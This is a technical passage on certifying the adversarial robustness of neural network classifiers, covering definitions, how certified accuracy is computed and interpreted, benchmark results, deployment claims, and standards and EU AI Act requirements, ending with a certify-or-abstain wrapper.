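The definition allows small changes to add up, so over a chain of n steps a score can move by as much as nδ and the label can change. Izza and Marques-Silva therefore consider the definition unsuitable for classifiers, as do Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen.

The bound does guarantee that an input keeps its label if its margin is greater than 2δ, because the top score can fall by at most δ and any other score can rise by at most δ. A score bound therefore implies the margin-based property for every threshold above 2δ. This threshold may be much higher than necessary, since the bound has to hold even where the scores change fastest, and 2δ assumes that the two scores move in opposite directions.

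For a controller, the scores are often what matters. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang et al., 2026) uses this kind of definition for one output at a time. Its example is adaptive cruise control, where the controller's actions should not differ drastically in similar traffic. If the output is an acceleration, there is no label to preserve, and δ directly limits the difference between the two actions.

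### Partitions and restricted regions

Some verification methods use categorical features to divide the domain into parts and compare only inputs in the same part:

For all x and all x′ with the same categorical values: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε implies F(x) = F(x′).

This creates gaps between the parts, so different parts can have different labels. But within a part, the numerical features still vary continuously, and the chain argument applies. A network for loan applications could base its decision on employment status but not on income, because every income would need the same label as the next. Athavale and colleagues (2024) criticize this restriction and explain that it limits the two methods they discuss to fairness. Because of the partition, the methods also miss any conflict between inputs in different parts. Athavale and colleagues' own definition can compare such inputs, because it gives each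 feature a separate tolerance and counts a changed category as a distance of 1.

A designer can also restrict the domain to a region D and require F(x) = F(x′) only for neighbours within D. This helps if D consists of separate pieces, each with its own label, but not if D is connected and contains a decision boundary. Realistic inputs may well form such separate pieces, since few photographs show something halfway between a cat and a truck. But Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen note that there is generally no formal description of the meaningful inputs, so they cover all inputs, including noise. A proof for all inputs also holds for the meaningful ones, but meaningless images may raise the margin it requires.

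Izza and Marques-Silva reject two common substitutes for a description of which inputs can occur. A finite list of inputs would be enough only if the designers knew all future inputs, in which case they wouldn't need machine learning. A probability distribution estimated from data may be wrong, and it gives unusual inputs a low probability without ruling them out. Izza and Marques-Silva are more open to explicit constraints that exclude impossible inputs, but they leave the effect on robustness to future work.

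Even if D contained exactly the realistic inputs, the guarantee might not cover adversarial images, because a natural photograph plus calculated noise may lie outside D. The definition could cover them by requiring only x to be in D and letting x′ be any input within ε of x. But the classifier would then have to be locally robust at every input in D, so by the midpoint argument any two realistic inputs with different labels would have to be more than 2ε apart.

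## How certified accuracy is computed and what it estimates

Nobody has a formal description of all realistic inputs, so researchers usually check local robustness at a sample of them and report the share that pass. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) explain in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* that the balls around test inputs are commonly used in place of all the relevant balls. The usual score from such a check is certified accuracy.

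### The procedure

To compute certified accuracy, an evaluator fixes a norm and a radius, takes a set of test inputs with known labels, and does the following for each input:

1. Run the network. If the label is wrong, the input fails.
2. If the label is right, run a certifier, which is a program that tries to prove that every input within the radius gets the same label. If it finds a proof, the input passes. Otherwise the input fails, whatever the reason.

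Certified accuracy is the number of passes divided by the number of test inputs, including the misclassified ones. It can therefore never exceed clean accuracy, the share of unperturbed test inputs that the network labels correctly.

The temperature network from earlier classifies readings of 70 degrees and above as "hot", although the engine is actually hot only from 75. Suppose the test readings are 20, 35, 50, 61, 68.5, 73, 78, 85, 92 and 99 degrees, and the radius is 2. The network is wrong only at 73, so its clean accuracy is 90%. Its output is stable around 73, but certified accuracy counts only correct outputs. Of the nine readings the network classifies correctly, only 68.5 is within 2 degrees of a reading it labels differently. A perfect certifier would therefore certify the other eight, giving a certified accuracy of 80%.

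Now suppose the certifier uses a bound of 5 per degree on how fast the hot score can change, when the true rate is 1. This bound allows the score to change by 10 within the radius, so the certifier can't certify any reading less than 10 degrees from the threshold. It now fails to certify 61 and 78 as well, and certified accuracy drops to 60% although the network is the same.

Attacks, by contrast, overestimate robustness when they miss a reading that changes the label. Suppose an attack tries only the readings one degree above and below each test reading. For 68.5, it tries 67.5 and 69.5, which both get the label "normal", but misses 70.5. All nine correctly classified readings keep their labels, so the accuracy under attack is 90%.

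### Robust accuracy and its two bounds

The quantity that these scores are meant to pin down is robust accuracy. If inputs X and their true labels Y come from some probability distribution, Brau and colleagues define the robust accuracy of a classifier F at radius ε as:

Acc(F, ε) = P(F(X) = Y and F is locally robust at X with radius ε).

Robust accuracy at radius 0 is ordinary accuracy. If every reading from 0 to 100 degrees is equally likely, the temperature network has a robust accuracy of 93% at radius 2, because it is either wrong or not robust from 68 degrees up to 75.

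A sound certifier never certifies an input that isn't robust, and an attack succeeds only if it finds a real counterexample. For any test set, it follows that:

certified accuracy ≤ share of inputs that are correct and robust ≤ accuracy under attack.

For the ten readings, these numbers are 60%, 80% and 90%. The middle one estimates robust accuracy, but computing it for a large network usually takes too much computation. Certified accuracy estimates a lower bound on robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack estimates an upper bound. The three numbers are guaranteed to be in this order only on the same test set, so certified accuracy can be higher than the true robust accuracy. For example, if all ten readings had been below 60 degrees, a perfect certifier would have given a score of 100%, although the true robust accuracy is 93%.

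The lower bound also requires a certifier that accounts for rounding in the deployed network. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses this problem for one family of certificates.

The gap between the two bounds can be tiny or enormous. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, compared two networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes with 10,000 test images. They trained the first network on adversarial examples, which is known as adversarial training. They trained the second with their own method, AD-CERT, which makes it imitate the first network while also keeping its interval bounds tight. They then ran a strong set of attacks called AutoAttack and a complete verifier, using an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. Their results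 divide the test images as follows:

| Outcome | Adversarial training | AD-CERT |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified without any perturbation | 11.3% | 20.8% |
| Label changed by the attack | 16.3% | 10.8% |
| Neither attacked successfully nor certified | 72.4% | 3.3% |
| Certified | about 0% | 65.1% |

For the AD-CERT network, the share of correct and robust images is between 65.1% and 68.4%. For the adversarially trained network, it could be from about 0% to 72.4%. The adversarially trained network may well be more robust, even though its certified accuracy is far lower. Certified accuracy measures how much robustness a certifier can prove, and robustness is much easier to prove for some networks than for others.

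The "about 0%" is an extrapolation from ten images. Melis and colleagues ran the verifier on each image for up to 1,000 seconds, and it proved none of them robust. Even if it could prove 26% of all the test images robust, it would still fail on ten in a row about one time in twenty.

### Why certifiers miss robust inputs

A complete verifier would close the gap if it had unlimited time. But complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so evaluators set a time limit and count undecided inputs as failures. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) measured verification time for CIFAR-10 networks from two training methods. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, verification took 1,311 hours for one method and 1,585 for the other. A limit of 100 seconds cut this to 208 and 227 hours without changing the paper's comparison of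 the methods.

Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen speed up verification by verifying several images together. Their verifier groups images that activate the network's units similarly and merges their balls at an intermediate layer. If the joint proof fails, the verifier separates out one suspect image and continues with the rest. This cut the average analysis time from 13 hours to 5. Because the method is complete, grouping doesn't lower the score.

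Bound propagation is much faster than complete verification. Interval arithmetic is its simplest form, and more refined versions use linear functions as bounds. Other incomplete certifiers replace each ReLU with simpler constraints and solve the resulting optimization problem. All of these incomplete methods may fail to certify a robust input.

How often this happens depends on how the network was trained. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Sidibomma et al., 2026) tested two classifiers of handwritten digits, each with 500 hidden units, at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. One certifier used linear programming (LP), and the other used semidefinite programming (SDP), which gives tighter bounds but took an average of five and a half hours per image.

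| How the network was trained | LP certifier | SDP certifier | Upper bound from an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an SDP-based bound | 42% | 88% | 90% |
| With an LP-based bound | 82% | 88% | 88% |

The network trained with the LP-based bound looks almost twice as robust as the other under the LP certifier, but both get the same score under the SDP certifier. For the LP-trained network, the SDP score equals the upper bound from the attack, so the network classifies exactly 88% of the test inputs correctly and robustly.

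One valid proof is enough to certify an input, so an evaluator can try several sound certifiers and count the input if any of them succeeds. In another test by Maleki and colleagues, the LP certifier proved 14% of the inputs robust, the SDP certifier 22%, and the two together 36%, with almost no overlap. The SDP certifier should have certified every input that the LP certifier did, but its solver often failed to converge.

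Lipschitz certifiers compare the network's margin with a bound on how fast its scores can change, as the imperfect certifier did for the temperature readings. They run the network only once per input, but a loose bound gives a small certified radius. They therefore work best on networks with a built-in bound, such as those in *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026).

Randomized smoothing certifies a different classifier, which takes a majority vote of the network's answers on many noisy copies of the input. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports that this typically takes 10,000 to 100,000 runs per input. Each certificate also has a small chance of being wrong. Hu and colleagues say this chance is typically below 0.1%, which they still consider too high for security-critical uses. That is a serious objection if a decision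 depends on one certificate, but it hardly affects certified accuracy, because a test of 500 images would produce at most 0.5 false certificates on average at that rate.

### Sampling error

A test set is only a sample, so a different one would give a somewhat different score. For a score p on n independently drawn test inputs, the usual 95% interval is approximately:

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n).

At 60% certified accuracy, the margin of error is about ±1 point for 10,000 images, ±3 points for 1,000 and ±4 points for 500. Hu and colleagues note that most evaluations of randomized smoothing use 1,000 images or fewer because they require so much computation, so small differences between smoothing scores mean little.

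Small differences on the full CIFAR-10 test set also need careful interpretation. At an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, AD-CERT has a certified accuracy of 65.08%, and its closest competitor in the results Melis and colleagues compare has 64.60%. Testing both networks on the same images gives a more precise comparison than using separate samples, but if their outcomes differed on 10% of the images, the 95% interval for the difference would still be about ±0.6 points, which is larger than AD-CERT's 0.48-point lead. The interval also doesn't account for randomness in training. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) compares recent gains in this field using a single training run per method.

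The formula assumes that the test images played no part in choosing the network. Kaulen and colleagues report that researchers in this field commonly tune their training settings on the test set. When Kaulen's team tuned on separate validation images, every method did worse on the test set, so they conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated performance. Careful tuning also matters more than many claimed advances. By searching for better settings for SABR, a 2023 method, they raised both its clean and certified accuracy by more than a percentage point over its earlier results. AD-CERT's half-point lead could therefore reflect tuning as much as a better method.

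### Current scores

The table gives recent results on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A LipNeXt network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 in the ℓ2 norm, so its scores can't change by more than its input does. SortNet is an earlier architecture with a similar constraint in the ℓ∞ norm. AD-CERT produces ordinary ReLU networks.

| Dataset | Network | Norm and radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
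|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | ℓ2, 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, same network | ℓ2, 72/255 | 92.7% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, same network | ℓ2, 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | AD-CERT | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 79.2% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | AD-CERT, separate network | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | SortNet | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 54.8% | 40.4% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | ℓ2, 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
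| ImageNet | LipNeXt, separate network | ℓ2, 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The LipNeXt results date from January 2026. They are the best in Hu and colleagues' comparison, which covers other Lipschitz-based networks but not randomized smoothing. The CIFAR-10 network has 512 million parameters, and its training data included synthetic images. A 256-million-parameter version trained without them reached 85.0% clean accuracy and 73.2% certified accuracy at 36/255. The ImageNet networks have about two billion parameters.

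Clean accuracy puts certified accuracy in context. On ImageNet at 36/255, LipNeXt is certified on 72% of the images it classifies correctly, but it misclassifies 43% of all images even without perturbation. Certified training usually involves a compromise between clean and certified accuracy, so Kaulen and colleagues recommend tuning each method many times and plotting the best available combinations of the two. They find that older and newer methods based on interval arithmetic perform about equally well at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, and conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled. At 8/255, SortNet is still 4.6 points ahead of AD-CERT.

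Lin and colleagues (2026) aim mainly to reduce the computation that smoothing requires. They report higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with nearly ten times less computation per input and speedups of up to 494 times on small devices. Their method treats the network's internal features as a linear function near the input, derives an approximate distribution of the class probabilities, and samples from that distribution instead of running the network on thousands of noisy inputs. The statistical confidence bound applies to the approximate distribution, so the certified accuracy is a lower bound for the real smoothed classifier only to the extent that the approximation is accurate.

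### Comparing norms and radii

The certified accuracies in the table can't be ranked together because they cover different sets of perturbations. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so changing each of them by 2/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of √3072 × 2/255, or about 111/255. This perturbation is in the ℓ∞ ball of radius 2/255 but just outside the ℓ2 ball of radius 108/255. The ℓ2 ball also contains perturbations that are far outside the ℓ∞ ball, such as a change of 108/255 to a single number.

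A certificate in one norm implies a weaker one in the other. An ℓ2 certificate of radius 108/255 covers every ℓ∞ perturbation up to 108/255 divided by 55.4, or about 1.95/255. LipNeXt's 55.8% is therefore also a valid certified accuracy at that ℓ∞ radius, though it is lower than AD-CERT's 65.1% at the slightly larger radius of 2/255. This comparison puts LipNeXt at a disadvantage because it was built for the ℓ2 norm and the conversion greatly shrinks its certified radius. However, *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) credits earlier work with state-of-the-art ℓ∞ results that came from converting the ℓ2 guarantees of smoothing.

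Even within a single norm, the choice of radius can reverse a ranking. Among the CIFAR-10 networks trained without synthetic images, the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt has a certified accuracy of 73.2% at 36/255, against 64.0% for an older network called AOL. At 108/255, AOL has the higher certified accuracy, 49.0% against 43.3%. Plotting each network's certified accuracy over many radii shows where the ranking reverses, but each curve must come from a single network. The two ImageNet scores for LipNeXt can't be joined into a curve because Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each radius, and the clean accuracy of the one for radius 1 is 16 points lower.

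Smoothing researchers often summarize the curve by the average certified radius. This is the mean, over all test inputs, of the largest radius the certifier can prove, with misclassified inputs counted as zero. It equals the area under the curve. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), for example, reports both a curve and an average ℓ2 radius of 2.886 for handwritten digits.

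The average certified radius can be high even when many test inputs are not certified. Suppose one classifier is certified up to radius 0.5 at every test input, and a second is certified up to radius 1.2 at half of them and not at all at the rest. The second has the higher average, 0.6 against 0.5, but at radius 0.4 its certified accuracy is 50%, while the first classifier's is 100%.

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) prove in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large average certified radius. For example, a classifier that labels every image "cat" is correct on the 1,000 cats in the CIFAR-10 test set and robust there at every radius. Its certified accuracy is 10% however large the radius, so the area under its curve has no limit. Sun and colleagues also achieved a state-of-the-art average on CIFAR-10 with techniques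 such as discarding hard training images and focusing on easy ones.

The average also depends on the amount of computation. If all the noisy copies of an input get the same label, 10,000 runs are enough to certify a radius of about 3.2 times the standard deviation of the noise, at 99.9% confidence. With 100,000 runs, the radius rises to about 3.8 times the standard deviation, although the classifier is no more robust.

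### One ball around each test image

AD-CERT's score of 65.08% corresponds to 6,508 proofs, each about the ball around one clean test image. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen acknowledge that there is no guarantee for unseen balls, such as those around new images, and they value the procedure mainly as a way to compare networks.

The balls are also far apart. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen report that the two closest images in the test set of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, are 0.33 apart in the ℓ∞ norm. So at radius 0.1, no two balls touch, and even the image halfway between those two images is outside every ball.

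Every input inside a certified ball gets the same label as the center, but it is not necessarily robust at the same radius. The temperature network is robust at 67.5 degrees with radius 2, because every reading from 65.5 to 69.5 gets the label "normal". The reading 69 lies in that range, so it is also labeled "normal". But the readings within 2 degrees of 69 go up to 71, and some of them get the other label. If the sensor's true reading is 69, an attacker who can shift it by up to 2 degrees can therefore change the label, despite the certificate at 67.5.

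Even a perfect score would not establish robustness everywhere. If all 10,000 test inputs passed, the share of inputs that fail could still be as high as 0.03% at 95% confidence. If the classifier uses more than one label on a connected domain, some inputs must fail, by the chain argument.

Certified accuracy is also an average, so you can't tell from it which inputs failed. A network that is certified at 60% of the images in each CIFAR-10 class has the same score as one that is certified at every image in six classes and none in the other four. If stop signs make up 3% of a test set of traffic signs, a network could have 97% certified accuracy without being certified at any stop sign.

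## Which deployment claims each definition supports

People who deploy a classifier make several kinds of claims about it, and each needs different evidence. For example, an average over test images can support a claim about future images in general, but not about any one of them.

| Claim | Property that supports it | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| An attack on a random input from the test distribution fails at least 60% of the time | Local robustness at a sample of clean inputs | Future inputs resemble the test set, and the attacker stays within the radius and doesn't choose the input |
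| No attack changed this particular answer | Local robustness at the input the system received | The attacker stays within the radius |
| No two accepted inputs within ε get different labels | Global robustness with abstention | None about the attacker or the distribution |
| The answer is correct | No robustness property alone | Someone has to supply the true label, or an estimate of accuracy |

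All four also need a sound certifier or verifier that accounts for the deployed system's arithmetic.

### An attack on a random input usually fails

Suppose an attacker gets an image drawn at random from the test distribution and may change it by any amount up to the radius. In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) prove that the network's accuracy on the perturbed images can't fall below its certified accuracy over the whole distribution. Any attack, including one not yet invented, can succeed only on images that the network misclassifies or the certifier fails to certify.

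Evaluators only know the score on a finite test set. Mangal and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to bound how far that score is likely to be from the score on the whole distribution. With 10,000 independent test images, a test score of about 61.2% is enough to claim with 95% confidence that the true score is at least 60%.

The theorem assumes that a perturbation never changes the true label. In the temperature example, the engine is hot from 75 degrees up. If an attacker tampers only with the sensor, moving a reading from 74 to 75.5, the engine is still at 74 degrees and "normal" is still the right answer. The assumption can fail only when the perturbation changes the object itself, for example by heating the engine.

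A bigger limitation is the assumption that the attacker has to accept whatever input comes up. Many real attackers can choose their input. Someone who wants to get a malicious PDF past a detector can choose which file to disguise, try several on a private copy of the detector, and send the one that works. If the network is certified at 60% of inputs and vulnerable at the other 40%, an attacker with five random files has a 92% chance of holding at least one vulnerable file. An attacker who can choose any file will almost always succeed. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) adds that an error on an adversarially chosen input may do more harm than an error on a random one. For example, misreading one stop sign at a busy junction is worse than misreading a hundred parking signs.

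Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that an attacker can use a certificate to narrow the search for adversarial examples, because it identifies a region that contains none. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

The claim also depends on the test distribution, which can change without any attacker. Suppose a traffic camera's test set has 75% daytime images, of which 76% are certified, and 25% night images, of which 12% are certified. The overall score is 60%. In winter, when half the images are taken at night, the same network's score drops to 44%. In general, the score can fall by as much as the share of probability that has moved to other inputs. Cullen and colleagues warn that results on standard datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10 may not carry over to the data a user cares about. For example, a published CIFAR-10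 score is good evidence about similar small photographs but weak evidence about medical scans.

### No attack changed this answer

An evaluator knows that the inputs in a test set are clean. A deployed system may receive an input that somebody has already perturbed, and without access to the original, it can't check whether the original belongs to the certified 60%.

The score doesn't give the probability that a particular answer is safe, either. Suppose all temperatures from 0 to 100 degrees are equally likely, and an attacker adds 2 degrees to every reading from 68 up to 70 and leaves the rest alone. The network's threshold is 70, so the attack changes 2% of all answers from "normal" to "hot". The altered readings all land between 70 and 72, where they mix with an equal number of genuine ones. If the system receives 70.5, there is a 50% chance that the attack changed the answer. The network's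 robust accuracy of 93% doesn't measure this chance, because it is an average over all clean readings, and the altered readings all fall in one narrow range.

The remedy is to check robustness at the received input, x̃. If the attacker moved the original input x by at most ε, then x lies within ε of x̃. If the network is also locally robust at x̃ with radius ε, it gives every input within that distance the same label, including x. The network would therefore have given the same answer without the attack, and checking this does not require knowing x. For example, if the temperature system receives a reading of 75, the original was between 73 and 77, and the network labels all of those readings "hot".

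This is still local robustness, but at an input that no test set contains, so the certifier has to run during deployment and the system needs a fallback for when no certificate is available.

With a norm, the attacker's changes are symmetric, so if x̃ is reachable from x, then x is reachable from x̃. Other threat models aren't symmetric. An attacker who can only heat a sensor can raise a reading but not lower it, so a system that receives 71 degrees has to check the readings below 71, not above. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) calls the set the defender has to check the inverse ball, which contains every clean input that the attacker could have turned into the received one.

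A deployed certifier may receive attacked inputs, so it makes sense to test it on them. *MRCert* (2026), which addresses attacks that paste a patch over part of an image, reports results on images that already contain such a patch separately from results on the ordinary test set. Without the separate test, we could miss that a certifier succeeds often on clean images but rarely on patched ones.

Mangal and colleagues state a theorem that an input which passes the check "is not an adversarial example", but Cullen and colleagues stress that adversarial examples can be certified too. Both are right, because they make different assumptions about the attacker. Suppose an attacker moves a reading from 60 degrees to 75. The network is robust at 75 with radius 2, so the certificate is valid, but the attack changed the answer from "normal" to "hot". Mangal and colleagues exclude this case by assuming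 that the attacker can move the reading by at most 2 degrees. That assumption can't be checked from the reading of 75 alone, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as how the sensor is built or who has access to it.

### No two accepted neighbours get different labels

The abstention-based definition of global robustness covers every pair of inputs, so it supports a claim that holds whichever starting point an attacker chooses and however the input distribution shifts. A shift may still make the system refuse far more inputs, because the claim doesn't limit refusals.

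The claim covers only inputs that the system accepts, so an attack can still turn a refusal into an answer. In the one-input network from earlier, with a confidence threshold of 0.75, an attacker can move −0.4, which the system refuses, to 1.1, which it accepts. To promise that no accepted answer is the result of an attack, the system's owner needs a network that is robust at every accepted input, which is the asymmetric property.

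Checks on test images can't establish either version. An ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 covers an interval of length at most 0.2 for each pixel, and the possible brightness values form an interval of length 1. With 784 pixels, the ball therefore fills at most this share of the space of images:

0.2⁷⁸⁴ ≈ 10⁻⁵⁴⁸.

Half of a black pixel's interval lies below zero, so the ball around a typical handwritten digit covers an even smaller share of the space. Covering the whole space would take at least 5⁷⁸⁴ (about 10⁵⁴⁸) balls.

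Checking the whole input space is realistic when a network has few inputs. MathWorks' *Verify Global Stability of ACAS Xu Neural Networks* does this for one of the ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks, which has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It divides the range of each input into 12 parts, giving 12⁵ = 248,832 boxes, and checks them all in about 16 seconds. The verifier proved that the advice is constant within each of 35.5% of the boxes, always "clear of conflict", and could not decide the rest.

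Even a proof for every box would not establish the claim about pairs, because two nearly identical situations can fall in different boxes. MathWorks suggests repeating the check with shifted grids, so that any two sufficiently close points share a box in at least one grid. This takes 2ⁿ grids for n inputs, which is 32 for five inputs and 2⁷⁸⁴ for 784.

### Whether volume is the right measure

The figure of 10⁻⁵⁴⁸ is less damaging to local checks than it looks, because almost all of the space is visual noise. The share of likely inputs that are safe is what matters for most users, and volume has little to do with that share.

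Sampling measures this share well because the margin of error for certified accuracy depends on the number of test images, not the number of pixels. A random sample supports a statistical conclusion about unseen neighbourhoods, although Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen are right that robustness in one set of neighbourhoods proves nothing about others.

The coverage calculation therefore rules out a proof about every input but does not affect the claim about random inputs. Which one a user needs depends mainly on whether an attacker can choose the input. For a program that sorts holiday photographs, a known failure rate is probably enough. For a face recognition system that opens a door, an attacker can choose what to show the camera, so a small vulnerable region that nobody would reach by accident may be enough to get in.

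Global definitions have the opposite problem, because they also constrain the network's behaviour on noise. To remove a conflict between two noise images, the designer may have to raise the confidence threshold, which makes the network refuse more real photographs. Boetius and Leue therefore suggest that the abstention-based definition may be preferable in some applications, because it lets a network be non-robust on noise as long as it marks such inputs as non-robust. A bound on score changes applies as strictly to noise as to photographs.

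### A stable answer can be wrong

None of the robustness properties implies that an answer is correct. The temperature network, for example, gave a stable but wrong answer at 73 degrees. Certifying correctness would require the true label at the time of use, and Brau and colleagues write that no current approach comes close to providing it.

Cullen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a classifier that ignores its input, like the one that labels every image "cat". It returns one particular class with probability 0.75 and other classes the rest of the time, so randomized smoothing would give it a radius of about 0.67 times the standard deviation of the noise at every input. The certificates would all be valid but contain no information about the images.

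A certificate at the received input still shows that, if the attacker stayed within the radius, the network gives the same answer as it would have for the clean input. The evaluator then only needs to know whether the network is right about the clean input. Test accuracy can help with that if it is measured on the inputs that the system accepts. But an attacker who can choose the input may pick one that the network already gets wrong, such as a temperature of 73 degrees, and then has no need to perturb it.

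In practice, stability and correctness often occur together. Mangal and colleagues cite work in which models trained for robustness tended to be more accurate at inputs where they were locally robust. A certificate can therefore be evidence that an answer is right, but the strength of that evidence depends on the network and has to be measured.

A verifier can prove that a network is correct over a region when someone knows the right answer there. MathWorks calls a network "stable" if small input changes have small effects and "robust" only if it is also correct. In the collision avoidance example, the verifier compares the network's answers across each box with its own answer at the centre, so the 35.5% measures stability. If an engineer supplied the correct advice at each centre instead, the same program would check whether the network gives that advice throughout the box.

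Cullen and colleagues worry that people will hear "certified" and assume that the system is secure, in which case certification could do more harm than good. They accept the reply that partial protection is still protection, but think the false sense of security is likely to outweigh that benefit. They offer no evidence on how users react, so this part of their case is conjecture. Their narrower point, that one can't tell a clean input from an attacked one by the certificate alone, follows from the definition.

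### Distance and meaning

All of these claims use a norm to decide which inputs count as neighbours. The norm is meant to identify changes too small to alter what a picture shows, but it does so only roughly.

Some changes that preserve an image's meaning are far larger than the usual radii. Rotating a photograph slightly or shifting it a few pixels sideways can change many pixel values by a lot. Mangal and colleagues also list attacks that use physical objects, including eyeglass frames that fool face recognition and stickers that cause a car to misclassify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. A certificate for an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 does not cover any of these changes.

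In other cases, the ball is too large and contains images whose meaning has changed. A network that is robust there is too robust, because it gives the same output for images that should be classified differently. *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Gupta et al., 2025) looks for such cases among the counterexamples found by a leading verifier. In one, the original image was a handwritten 0 and the counterexample looked like both a 0 and a 6. The network classified the counterexample as a 6, which violates local robustness even though a person might give the same answer.

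To estimate how common this is, they inspected the counterexamples for a digit classifier by hand, using an ℓ∞ radius of 0.03. They report that 12.9% had a label that a person would accept, but their counts, 79 of 695, give 11%. For a CIFAR-10 network, it was 35 of 615, or 6%. They suggest that the rate is higher for digits because many handwritten digits resemble more than one number. Most of the counterexamples were real errors, so the norm was a reasonable guide at this radius, but using it meant counting some sensible answers as errors.

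A robustness claim can become absurd at larger radii. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) describes a defence claimed to be robust to perturbations larger than the average distance between an MNIST image and the nearest image of a different digit. If a 4 and a 9 are closer together than the radius, no classifier can label both correctly and be robust at either.

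A direct definition of "same meaning" would be better, but nobody has one that a verifier could use. Mangal and colleagues argue that there can't be one in general. Using a second neural network to judge whether two images are similar would make the proof worthless, because an attacker could fool both networks at once.

Afzal and colleagues tried a version of this in which a group of nine digit classifiers voted on the plausible labels for each original image, and the network was allowed to output any of those labels. On the network they inspected by hand, this reduced the share of unfair counterexamples to 3%. But the group was unreliable. In the earlier check, 13 of the 48 counterexamples it marked as reasonable answers were real errors, and it missed 44 reasonable answers.

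Mangal and colleagues therefore defend norms as a minimum requirement. A network whose output changes when every pixel changes by an amount too small to see is unlikely to be safe against stronger attacks. Norms also help with some other transformations, such as rotation, where a verifier can bound the angle instead of the pixel changes.

### What standards and the law ask for

ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), the international standard on formal methods for neural networks, distinguishes local from global robustness. According to the standard, local properties start from a sample in the test dataset and are more common because they are easier to specify, but their guarantees don't extend to other samples. ISO/IEC considers global properties practical where each input has a clear meaning, as in aircraft collision avoidance, and harder to specify where it doesn't, as with single pixels.

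The standard's main tool is a "stability criterion", which must hold throughout a stated domain, not just for a set of examples such as a validation dataset. For a classifier, this means that one particular decision must hold for every input in the domain. A certificate for the ball around a test image shows that the decision holds throughout that ball, but certified accuracy doesn't show that it holds throughout any larger domain.

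This criterion is a safety property even though it covers a whole region, because it relies on knowing the expected output in advance. It therefore differs from the global robustness of earlier sections. It suits regions where the right answer is constant, but it does not help at the boundary between two classes, where pairs of inputs must be compared. A draft of the next part, ISO/IEC 24029-3, defines stability as the ability to "produce invariant output under specified perturbations on input". That wording would fit a local or a global property, depending on which inputs the user specifies.

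In the European Union, Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. These obligations will apply to standalone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems embedded in products from 2 August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* page now gives these starting dates. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the delay was partly meant to ensure that the necessary technical standards are ready before companies must comply.

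The article covers both accidents and attacks. The European Commission's *Article 15* summary lists resilience to errors, inconsistencies and faults separately from protection against cyberattacks, which include adversarial examples. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) relates this to the distinction in machine learning research between adversarial and non-adversarial robustness, the latter of which often concerns shifts in the input distribution. The requirement of consistent performance over the lifecycle also suggests that such shifts matter. A score from a test set collected before release is poor evidence of that consistency unless somebody repeats the test as conditions change.

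Article 15 of the EU AI Act does not prescribe local or global robustness, or specify a norm, radius or minimum score. The appropriate level of robustness will depend largely on the standards and benchmarks that follow. For now, *Article 15*, by the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, provides a checklist that includes documented error rates and reports of tests under difficult or imperfect conditions. Certified accuracy would fit easily into such a report as evidence about random inputs from the test distribution.

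The law's provisions on attacks cover more than a test report can show. The law describes adversarial examples as inputs designed to make the model err, with no limit on the size of the change, so a certificate at a fixed radius covers only some of them. It also calls for measures to detect and respond to attacks, where appropriate. Detection and response have to happen while the system is running, when the only input available to check is the one that has just arrived.

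## Answering only when the prediction can be certified

For each input, a system can run the network, try to certify the predicted label, and answer only if the certifier succeeds. A wrapper around the network handles these steps, so the network doesn't change.

### The wrapper and the midpoint proof

For a network F and a certification radius r, the wrapper handles each input x as follows:

1. Compute the label F(x).
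2. Run a sound certifier, which tries to prove that every input within r of x also gets the label F(x).
3. If the certifier finds a proof, return F(x). Otherwise, return ⊥.

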